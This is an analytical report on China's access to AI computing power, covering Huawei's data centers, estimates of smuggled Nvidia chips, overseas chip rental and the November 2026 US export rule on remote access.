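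*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings can use, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1,112,000 H100s, so Horinger has about 7 per cent as much computing power. The 90 per cent interval for Horinger, 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, gives a range of 3 to 13 per cent.

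Harithas was right about the number of chips. Horinger has more than 100,000, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts 141,500 at another site in Inner Mongolia, VNET Bayin Ulanqab, which ByteDance may be using. But Colossus 2 now has about 440,000 processors, each more than three times as fast as a 910C. Matching its peak speed would take nearly 1.5 million 910Cs, and Huawei had sold 907,000 by the end of March 2026. Even if Beijing had moved all of those to one site, they would have had about 60 per cent of Colossus 2's peak speed and a smaller share of its useful output in training.

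Comparing sites does not show how much computing power each laboratory can use. Huawei's campus probably serves many customers, and Anthropic and the software company Cursor share Colossus 2 with its owner. The average leading Chinese developer has about 325,000 H100-equivalents, three times as many as the VNET site, so it must already spread its work over several places. Harithas expects China to hide some clusters, perhaps at aluminium smelters, where their electricity use would not stand out. Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but they could have missed a disguised one.

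A Chinese laboratory also doesn't need a cluster as large as Colossus to train a model like today's best Chinese ones. Cunningham estimates that pre-training Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The 105,000 910Cs at Horinger could perform that many in 16 to 29 days at 30 per cent utilisation, if they made progress 40 to 75 per cent of the time. This assumes that Huawei can reach the same utilisation with 105,000 chips as with 6,000, which nobody has shown. The final run may also account for a fifth or less of the compute that a new model requires, with experiments using much of the rest.

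Harithas himself expects the strategy to fail in the long run, once a single model needs millions of chips. The largest sites are growing fast enough to make that a near-term problem. *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of an Epoch AI analysis, finds that the record for the largest site doubles every seven months. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) projects that the VNET site will triple to 341,000 H100-equivalents by September 2027. If the record keeps doubling at that rate from Colossus 2's level in June 2026, the largest site will have about 4.7 million H100-equivalents by then, and the VNET site will have fallen from 10 per cent of the largest site's size to 7 per cent.

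Huawei has announced a larger cluster made up of 64 of its 8,192-chip groups. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) gives its speed as 524 × 10¹⁸ eight-bit operations a second, or about 265,000 H100-equivalents. The cluster would use about 524,000 Ascend 950DTs, more than Huawei can make in 2026, and would have about a quarter of Colossus 2's current capacity.

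## Smuggled chips

Chinese developers also use American chips that are illegal to sell to them. In a practice called diversion, a seller ships controlled chips to a declared buyer in a permitted country, and someone then sends them on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the total through the end of 2025 was about 660,000 H100-equivalents, three quarters of what Huawei was expected to produce in 2026. The true figure could be less than half or more than twice that. Many of the chips are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. China cannot legally buy Blackwell chips or make any as good.

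### Why diversion happens

Chips are smuggled into China mainly because they sell for more there. Controlled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged, according to Epoch AI. One batch in its records cost about $50 million and sold for $103 million, and another cost $180 million and sold for $230 million. The markup has to pay every middleman, some of whom risk prison, but it is large enough to keep attracting people. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise. In August 2024 the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have them. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion article, cites a later report in the same newspaper that China's Ministry of State Security has made getting around the controls on AI technology a national priority.

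Demand for smuggled chips depends partly on what China can buy legally. In April 2025, Washington required licences for exports of Nvidia's H20 to China. The Financial Times found that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips between then and July. Demand seemed to ease when Washington relented. Beijing then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the grey market recovered.

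Nvidia designs chips that server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build into computers and sell to cloud companies and distributors, who may resell them. Each seller can check its own customer far more easily than its customer's customers. In the largest American case, prosecutors allege that the declared buyer ordered many more servers than it could store or use, and that brokers moved most of them to China.

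A seller could notice a mismatch like that by checking, but sellers have little incentive to check. Checking costs money, and they lose a customer if they find a problem. A seller's legal liability also depends largely on what it knew. The export rules treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, but prosecutors have to prove that the seller did this.

BIS, which enforces the controls, could look for smuggled chips instead, but it is short of staff and can be slow. American authorities began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in 2024, but the Commerce Department did not put it on the Entity List until November 2026. The department has also not always caught doubtful buyers who applied openly. *The China syndrome* cites a New York Times report that the department approved H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose registered address was empty.

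### The cases in court

The largest case concerns Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people connected with the company. A new indictment announced in December added Shuwei Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company. It alleges that Shao conspired with Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and former sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang to divert more than $2.5 billion of servers to China (US Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026).

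Liaw has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Ting-Wei Sun, a former contractor, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to break the export controls and to smuggle goods. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance process.

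The December indictment also alleges that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. This is the most direct public link so far between Megaspeed and diversion. But prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed either, and the company says its business is lawful. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of the company. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November that his country's own investigation would continue, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia has stepped up its inquiries too, and that Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips.

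In a separate fraud case, Singapore's prosecutors allege that companies made false statements when they bought servers from Dell and Supermicro. Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026) reported charges against four firms in July and said the servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, went from Singapore to Malaysia. In November prosecutors charged a fifth person, a company director, with 41 offences over 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). At eight chips each, the usual number in an AI server, that would be about 7,300 chips. Because the charges are for fraud rather than breaches of American export law, Singapore can prosecute without showing where the servers ended up.

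The two cases that dominate every count of smuggled chips, Supermicro and Megaspeed, have not yet come to trial. Proof is strongest in much smaller cases, such as one involving a company called Hao Global, which led to a plea deal in the United States. The defendants' 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia says it complied with the law and did not knowingly sell to smugglers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House investigators on 1 December 2026 that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them, and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that Huang's position had shifted by the end of the 11-hour interview. According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang accepted under oath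 that some Nvidia chips had reached China, which he had previously denied.

Two days later Huang publicly told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and was strengthening its safeguards.

Nvidia's best argument is that the US government never formally told it to stop selling to Megaspeed. BIS can send a seller an "is informed" letter, which says that sales to a named customer need a licence. Nvidia says it received no such letter about Megaspeed, which was not on the Entity List at the time, and that it stopped selling to the company in June 2025 anyway. That weakens the claim that Nvidia ignored a warning. But Gioino notes that Commerce Department investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records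 a month before it stopped, so Nvidia knew by then that the government was interested in those sales.

Huang's testimony revealed little about how carefully Nvidia had checked Megaspeed. According to the committee's Republican majority, he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia sold to Megaspeed, what checks it made or why it ended the sales. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that House investigators counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". Megaspeed had imported billions of dollars of Nvidia's hardware, so his not knowing such details is more surprising than it would be for a smaller customer. Nvidia has since delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export violations, and says it is cooperating with the government.

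Nvidia's defence concerns what it knew and whether it broke the law. Since Huang's concession, the company no longer disputes that chips are diverted, but the scale of the diversion is still in question.

### Estimates from known cases

Epoch AI starts by listing every public allegation of diversion from 2024 and 2025, except attempts known to have failed. The list totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two unproven cases, Supermicro (141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (111,000), make up nine tenths of the H100-equivalent total. The other ten cases total fewer than 30,000.

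Both large figures are uncertain. The original Supermicro indictment alleges $2.5 billion of sales to the intermediary, but it explicitly alleges only that $510 million of servers reached China, in April and May 2025. Other passages imply that most of the servers did, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them reached China. The Megaspeed figure comes from Bloomberg, which reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may have gone to China, but some could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's range for the number diverted therefore starts at zero.

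Epoch AI also treated the two cases as separate because, in April 2026, the intermediary in the Supermicro indictment appeared to be a different company from Megaspeed. The December indictment alleges that part of the scheme served Megaspeed and its customers, so some chips may be in the list twice. If the Supermicro figure included every missing Megaspeed chip, the list's total would fall to about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

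The larger problem is undetected smuggling, as a rough version of Epoch AI's calculation shows. If three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, the reported cases add up to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that about 80 per cent of what is reported is accurate, which leaves about 150,000. The estimated total is then 150,000 divided by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect.

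| Share detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's full simulation, which varies all these quantities at once, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate, as in the table, gives close to the same range, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from that rate.

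There is little evidence for any particular detection rate. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 per cent, influenced by estimates that the authorities detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. It argues that detecting smugglers is easier than stopping shipments, because catching a repeat offender once can reveal years of earlier deals. But a rate of 25 per cent would mean that some 450,000 H100-equivalents arrived undetected. That would take three more operations as large as the alleged Supermicro scheme, or 45 that moved 10,000 H100s each. Either is possible, since the market had dozens of sellers, but very large schemes are harder to hide, which is a reason to think the true rate is somewhat higher.

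### Estimates from the resale market

Analysts can also estimate the number of smuggled chips from sales in China. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. They estimated that about 140,000 smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a 90 per cent range of 20,000 to 800,000.

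The method is simple, but the data for both inputs are poor. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 uses this method and assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in all. Reporters counted the dealers from online advertisements. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 in July 2024 and spoke to 25, and the New York Times found nearly 100 and spoke to 11. Some advertisers may have had no chips, and two dealers offering the same shipment would be counted separately.

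Sales per dealer are even less certain. Many dealers told the Journal that they received dozens of chips a month, while one told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. If 70 dealers each sold three dozen chips a month, they would sell about 30,000 a year in total, compared with 210,000 if each filled one order of 250 a month.

Some buyers import chips themselves rather than through dealers, so Epoch AI scales the result up, assuming that dealers handle about 82 per cent of the trade. It also allows for bigger dealers during the H20 ban of 2025, when one company reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips. This method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

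Epoch AI combines the two methods by repeatedly drawing a value from each and averaging them, with more weight on the known cases. The median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure despite that weighting, because both distributions include a few very large values that pull the averages up. Averaging also narrows the range to between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The narrower range is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent, and they probably aren't, since both methods draw on the same few newspaper investigations. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000, but its calculation from known cases alone allows for a total of 180,000.

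ChinaTalk estimates that 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. This is within Epoch AI's range but does little to confirm it, because both estimates rely on the same CNAS work. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward, and Epoch AI used the CNAS work to build its resale model. Epoch AI's total is 47 per cent higher because it counts 23 per cent more chips and assumes that they include more Blackwells and are 19 per cent faster on average. Epoch AI's assumption about speed is better supported. The Financial Times found that the B200, a Blackwell chip, was the most sought-after model and widely available, and the Supermicro indictment describes B200 shipments from April 2025.

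By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips provided a third of the computing power inside China. The low end of its range puts the share at about a sixth, and the high end at more than half. If the total also includes chips that Chinese companies lawfully rent abroad, the median share falls to a little over a fifth.

### Trade records

Customs records provide evidence that doesn't depend on journalists or prosecutors. The usual method is to compare what one country says it shipped with what another says it received. In *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) find that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there.

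Most of that mismatch could arise without any smuggling. Suppose a $400,000 server made in Taiwan goes to Malaysia and then to China. Taiwan records an export to Malaysia because it lists exports by destination, while China records an import from Taiwan because it lists imports by where they were made. The two sets of records then differ by $400,000, even if the machine is an ordinary web server that anyone may sell to China. The ratio of 75 therefore shows that many Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries, but not which chips they contain.

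Comparing China's records with those of the country in the middle solves part of this problem, but the two sets of records can also differ for reasons other than smuggling. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values don't. A server that leaves in December may arrive in January, and two customs offices may classify the same machine differently. Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may not appear in the middle country's export figures. A reseller's markup also widens the gap, since a server can leave one country at $400,000 and enter the next at $700,000. To measure smuggling, an analyst would have to estimate each of these effects and subtract it.

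The price per machine is better evidence. Nanos and colleagues divide the value of the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia by their number and get $350,000 to $450,000 each, after a steep rise in 2026. Ordinary servers are far cheaper. If one costs $10,000 and an AI server costs $450,000, an average of $400,000 means 89 per cent of the machines are AI servers. Probably no other product in that customs category would produce such an average.

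Nanos and colleagues estimate that this trade is worth about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that would buy 27,500 servers containing 220,000 chips, equivalent to 220,000 H100s if they are all H200s and about 550,000 if they are all B300s. Lawful imports explain only a little of the trade, since the roughly 20,000 H200s that reached ByteDance and Tencent would fill 2,500 servers worth about $1 billion. The lawful share could grow, because the Commerce Department has approved sales of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to China, and those would look the same as smuggled chips in customs records.

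The method works because smugglers have had more reason to deceive the exporting country than the importing one. That is less true now that Beijing requires approval for imports of Nvidia's chips. If importers hide the chips from Chinese customs, the method would underestimate the trade. The figures for Malaysia and Indonesia also omit chips sent on from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe to be the largest source.

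### The claim of 1.5 gigawatts

SemiAnalysis also makes the largest public claim, which is that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. If they were all B300s, at the 2.1 kilowatts per chip used at Colossus 2, there would be about 710,000 of them, equivalent to 1.8 million H100s. If they were all H100s, which need about 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling and other equipment, there would be 1.1 million. Both estimates would be higher if the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips themselves.

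Most of the data behind the claim is private, but the reasoning is clear. SemiAnalysis compares the number of chips that factories ship with the number it can find in data centres outside China, and the first number is consistently larger. The weakness of this method is that any chip SemiAnalysis fails to find elsewhere appears to be in China. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so missing 5 per cent of them would add a million to the apparent number smuggled, which is more than Epoch AI's median estimate. Chips sitting in warehouses or waiting for a building to get power would also inflate the total.

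The claim is also closer to the other estimates than it looks, because it dates from December 2026 and Epoch AI's count stops a year earlier. The trade records suggest 220,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents for 2026. Adding these to Epoch AI's 660,000 gives 0.9 to 1.2 million, which overlaps the lower part of the range implied by 1.5 gigawatts. About a million by late 2026 is a reasonable central guess, but half or twice as many would not be surprising.

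Smuggling may have become harder since then. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro have told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. Epoch AI suggested in April that the breakup of several large operations might reduce the flow, but the rise in prices per machine during 2026 is evidence against this. The flow will probably depend more on whether the November measures last.

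### Location checks and inspections

Some members of Congress want advanced chips to report where they are. The most reliable way to do this relies on the speed of light. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that nobody can read or copy. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

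maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres. The nearest Chinese province is about 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A chip can delay its reply and seem farther away, but it can't answer faster than light allows.

The test can therefore confirm that a chip is where its owner says, but it can't show where a missing chip has gone. A slow reply may come from China, or from Malaysia over a congested network, because real cables take detours and equipment adds delays. If 1 per cent of a million correctly declared chips failed the test on a given day, there would be 10,000 false alarms, though repeating the test would clear most of them. The test also needs servers close to the chips, especially near China. Hanoi is about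 150 kilometres from the border, so a server there has to receive a chip's reply within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China.

Chips that never respond to a location check are the harder problem. A smuggler can leave a machine disconnected, and the check then shows only that the chip has stopped responding. If this happens early, investigators can still use it to decide which buyer to visit. It does little good if the seller keeps supplying that buyer, or if BIS has nobody to send. Location checks would also come too late for chips already in China. A software update might add the feature to some older models, but the people holding smuggled ones would have no reason to install it.

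Inspections need no new technology. An inspector visits the declared data centre and compares the serial numbers on the machines with the seller's records. This works very well against large diversions. Bloomberg's figures imply that 37 per cent of Megaspeed's chips were missing. With that share missing, checking ten serial numbers at random would reveal at least one missing chip 99 times out of 100. If only 1 per cent were missing, the inspector would have to check about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of discovering a missing chip.

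Inspection results hold only for the day of the visit, because the owner can move the machines afterwards. Some visits also have purposes other than detecting smuggling. Epoch AI describes a $120 million order so large that Nvidia sent staff to the site, mainly to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted. Inspectors also have to know which buildings to visit, and small dealers who sell a few dozen chips at a time may have no data centre. Location checks would cover those chips better, while inspectors can find out why a chip has stopped replying to the checks.

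Neither would flag a chip that is in Malaysia, where its owner declared it, but is used all day by a Chinese company that rents it lawfully.

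## Renting advanced chips in other countries

Chinese companies can use advanced chips without importing them. An engineer in Beijing can send a program and its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there on Nvidia's newest chips, and copy the finished model back. Until November 2026 this was lawful at almost any scale. Pilz and Khan project that Chinese companies will be using about 670,000 B300-equivalents outside China at the end of 2026, roughly a third of the computing power available to them. That is about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice what Epoch AI expected Huawei to make that year.

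### How a company rents, and why it could

Distance is a small obstacle to training models abroad. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens to train V4-Pro, which would take up about 130 terabytes at four bytes each. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send that data abroad in 29 hours and bring back the finished 800-gigabyte model in 11 minutes.

The simplest arrangement is for a Chinese company to rent chips from a foreign cloud company by the hour or the month. If a bigger customer wants a whole data centre, a local firm can raise the money, buy the chips and lease the data centre to it for several years. The customer can use the site much as if it owned it, but the local firm owns the chips. A Chinese company can also buy chips through a foreign subsidiary.

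Leasing and cloud rental were both lawful because the controls applied to exports, and the US government did not regard renting as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. It did not anticipate in either opinion that a customer would rent tens of thousands of chips because it could not legally buy them.

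Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. The AI Diffusion Rule replaced that requirement with a broader one, so when the Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025, exporters could not tell whether the earlier requirement still applied. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026), the department confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knows how many chips went to such subsidiaries in the intervening year. The department's guidance let data centres keep using the chips they already had.

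### How much China rents

The published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, cover different dates, and use different units. The figure of 670,000 appears twice with different meanings.

| Source | What it covers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| King, lower bound | Rentals known from press reports, May 2026 | 670,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Central estimate, end of 2025 | 1.0 million |
| Pilz and Khan | Projection for the end of 2026 (670,000 B300-equivalents) | 1.7 million |
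| King, upper bound | All capacity that anyone could rent | 9 million |

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates the upper bound by subtraction. About 20 million H100-equivalents were sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves 16 million. Subtracting what the leading American laboratories use leaves 11 million, and accounting for a category of unidentified buyers lowers the total to 9 million. Banks, universities and everyone else who rents AI chips must share that capacity, so the figure is a ceiling and a poor guide to how much China actually uses. King thinks the true number is probably near the lower bound, if the press reports are accurate. But reporters can only count the deals they hear about, which is a reason to expect a higher number.

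Pilz and Khan's higher figure is plausible because the trade has been growing fast. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports a forecast of one million H100-equivalents of remote access in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast dates from October, before the new rule, so the increase of 1.8 million is a rough measure of the growth Washington might prevent.

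Cloud providers could settle most of this from their own records. To bill customers, a provider has to track how many chips each one used, of what type, where and for how long. Adding up those records by the customer's parent company would replace King's range with a fairly exact total. The records would also help separate training from serving customers, because a training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks, while customer demand rises and falls with the time of day. Some doubt would remain because a provider may not know who is renting its chips through resellers. King is not aware of any provider that shares such figures with the public or the US government. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), BIS began mapping the rentals only in August 2026, after Kimi K3 came out.

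National totals also hide large differences between companies. ByteDance runs TikTok and other services around the world, so it has foreign revenue, subsidiaries and an ordinary business reason to lease data centres abroad. The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle inside the United States. DeepSeek has no comparable foreign business, and most of what outsiders know about its hardware concerns China, including its 16,000 Ascend chips and the site it plans in Inner Mongolia. A count of chips inside China may therefore come close to DeepSeek's total but miss much of ByteDance's. Losing access to chips abroad would also hurt ByteDance far more than DeepSeek.

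### Counting the same chip twice

Adding the number of rented chips to the number smuggled could count some chips twice. Epoch AI lists Megaspeed's roughly 50,000 missing chips as possibly diverted to China, but an analyst who assumes that Megaspeed rented all its chips to Chinese customers would count the same chips as rented.

SemiAnalysis, which infers smuggling from chips it cannot account for, runs the same risk. If a Chinese company leases a building in Malaysia that SemiAnalysis doesn't know about, the chips there will look smuggled, and an estimate based on lease contracts will count them again.

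Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such traces can indicate which kind of chip a developer used, but not which country it was in, so the same model could support a high estimate of either smuggling or overseas rental.

The safest way to avoid counting chips twice is to assign each chip one location on a given date, and to count it as smuggled only if it is in China. About a million smuggled H100-equivalents and 1.7 million in use abroad at the end of 2026 would total 2.7 million, but an overlap of 200,000 would reduce that to 2.5 million. This error is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. It matters more for judging policy, because smuggling calls for better enforcement, while lawful rental calls for new rules.

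### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), still controls the chips, but the controls now depend on which customers their owner will serve. It doesn't redefine renting as an export.

Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, and to both direct and indirect access. BIS will review applications case by case, so it may approve some.

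If a data centre buys chips for other customers and later starts providing significant computing power to Chinese ones, its owner or operator needs a licence. Chip sellers, foreign chip factories and data centres must also investigate who owns or controls their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that companies can't use the usual exemption for foreign-made products with a small share of American content.

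Morrison Foerster explains that computing power counts as significant above 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s or 300 B300s. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than a year to perform the 10²⁵ operations used to train DeepSeek's V4-Pro. They could still generate about 130 million short answers a day with a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time. The threshold therefore blocks large training runs much more effectively than it blocks modest commercial services.

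A Chinese laboratory could try to stay under the limit by renting a little from many data centres, but it would need more than 130 of them to assemble 100,000 H100-equivalents. It also couldn't readily combine them for one training run, because the rule adds together the computing power of data centres that are networked to work as a unit.

A data-centre operator that was providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or it will "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that wants to expand, but weaker for one that already has its chips and has leased them all to a single Chinese tenant. The law firm Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the government's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements could be challenged.

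Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), whoever the customer is. Sales to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor, though serving Chinese customers above the threshold still requires a licence. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list, and it threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

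Chip manufacturers such as TSMC must presume that an advanced logic chip ordered by an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip, unless they can show otherwise in one of several permitted ways. The rule removes some of those ways, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. This makes it harder for Huawei and others to have accelerators made abroad through intermediaries, as Huawei did with TSMC, though it has little to do with renting.

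The licence requirement for data centres doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that selects videos on TikTok. That exemption is valuable to ByteDance and hard to police, because chips used to recommend videos can also train language models. As written, the rule also seems to exclude data centres inside the United States, because chips used there are not exported. A start-up that moves both its headquarters and its parent company from China to Singapore might avoid the requirement too, although sellers would have to ask who controls it.

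Chinese models can also run on American chips without a Chinese company renting the chips. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that American chips and cloud services help those models spread. An American or Malaysian company can download an open-weight model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and offer it to its own customers. Moonshot gains users and influence this way, but no chips for training its next model.

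The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would go further than the rule by defining remote access itself as an export, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. BIS could then regulate the rental service directly, and cloud companies would have to verify their customers and the final users.

### The first effects

Chinese companies began preparing before the rule appeared. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises a Reuters article of 12 November based on three unnamed sources. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing foreign capacity, some companies had contacted data centres to reserve it, and smaller laboratories were considering doing the same in Southeast Asia. These efforts probably came too late to help much, because reservations above the threshold now need a licence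 too.

In Southeast Asia, operators must choose between keeping their Chinese tenants and getting more American chips, unless BIS licenses both. Some seem to be losing that choice because of the reported halt in server deliveries to parts of the region. Nanos and colleagues write that suppliers and investors are pulling back from anything related to China. The effect on chips already in use will become clearer after the February deadline.

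Moonshot has reportedly looked at data centres in Europe. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says the company was mainly interested in capacity for running models but also asked about training clusters. Europe is outside the five-country list, but the rule still applies there, so a European data centre also needs a licence to supply a Chinese customer above the threshold.

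*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips abroad. The interval is now about six months, since Kimi K2.5 came out in January and Kimi K3 in July. If each new Moonshot model trails the American frontier by five months at release, and the lag grows until the next release, the average lag is eight months with a release every six months and 11 months with a release every year. China's overall gap would widen by less because other laboratories release models in between, but several of them also rent chips abroad.

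### Whether to allow supervised rental

Because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews licences case by case, it could still let Chinese companies rent large numbers of chips under supervision. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) examines a version in which Chinese companies rent through the largest American cloud companies. The provider would verify each customer, record its chip use, and cut it off if it broke the conditions. BIS set a partial precedent in its January 2026 rule on H200 exports, which required checks against unauthorised remote use of those chips.

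The best argument for supervised rental is that a provider can switch off a rented chip, but nobody can recall one that has been sold or smuggled. The Carnegie Endowment lists three benefits of leaving cloud access open: the US government can see what Chinese companies are doing, American firms keep their market share, and Washington keeps leverage for later. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, a million H100-equivalents in constant use would bring in $17.5 billion a year. Chinese developers would also keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, so Huawei's would improve more slowly.

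If King is right that providers don't share customer data with the government, the benefit of seeing what Chinese companies do is mostly hypothetical so far. Supervision would have to require providers to report to the government. Even then, a provider can see how many chips a customer uses and how busy those chips are, but not necessarily what the customer is training. Closer inspection would reveal more but would also drive away customers with secrets to protect.

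Washington's leverage is also limited, because switching off the chips could delay a customer's next model but wouldn't take back one already copied home. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, opposes any access. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he welcomes the November rule and says America's most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

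The two sides disagree most about timing and dependence. Rhodium describes one camp, including Anthropic, as thinking that AI may soon speed up its own development so much that a lead of months becomes decisive. If so, renting out chips now would be a mistake whatever the revenue. The other camp, which includes Nvidia's Jensen Huang, expects more gradual progress, in which case keeping China dependent on American chips is worth more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* provides recent evidence against the second view, finding that allowing H200 sales does not seem to have changed China's drive to replace American technology. Rented chips may create even less dependence, since Beijing can use them as a stopgap while Huawei expands.

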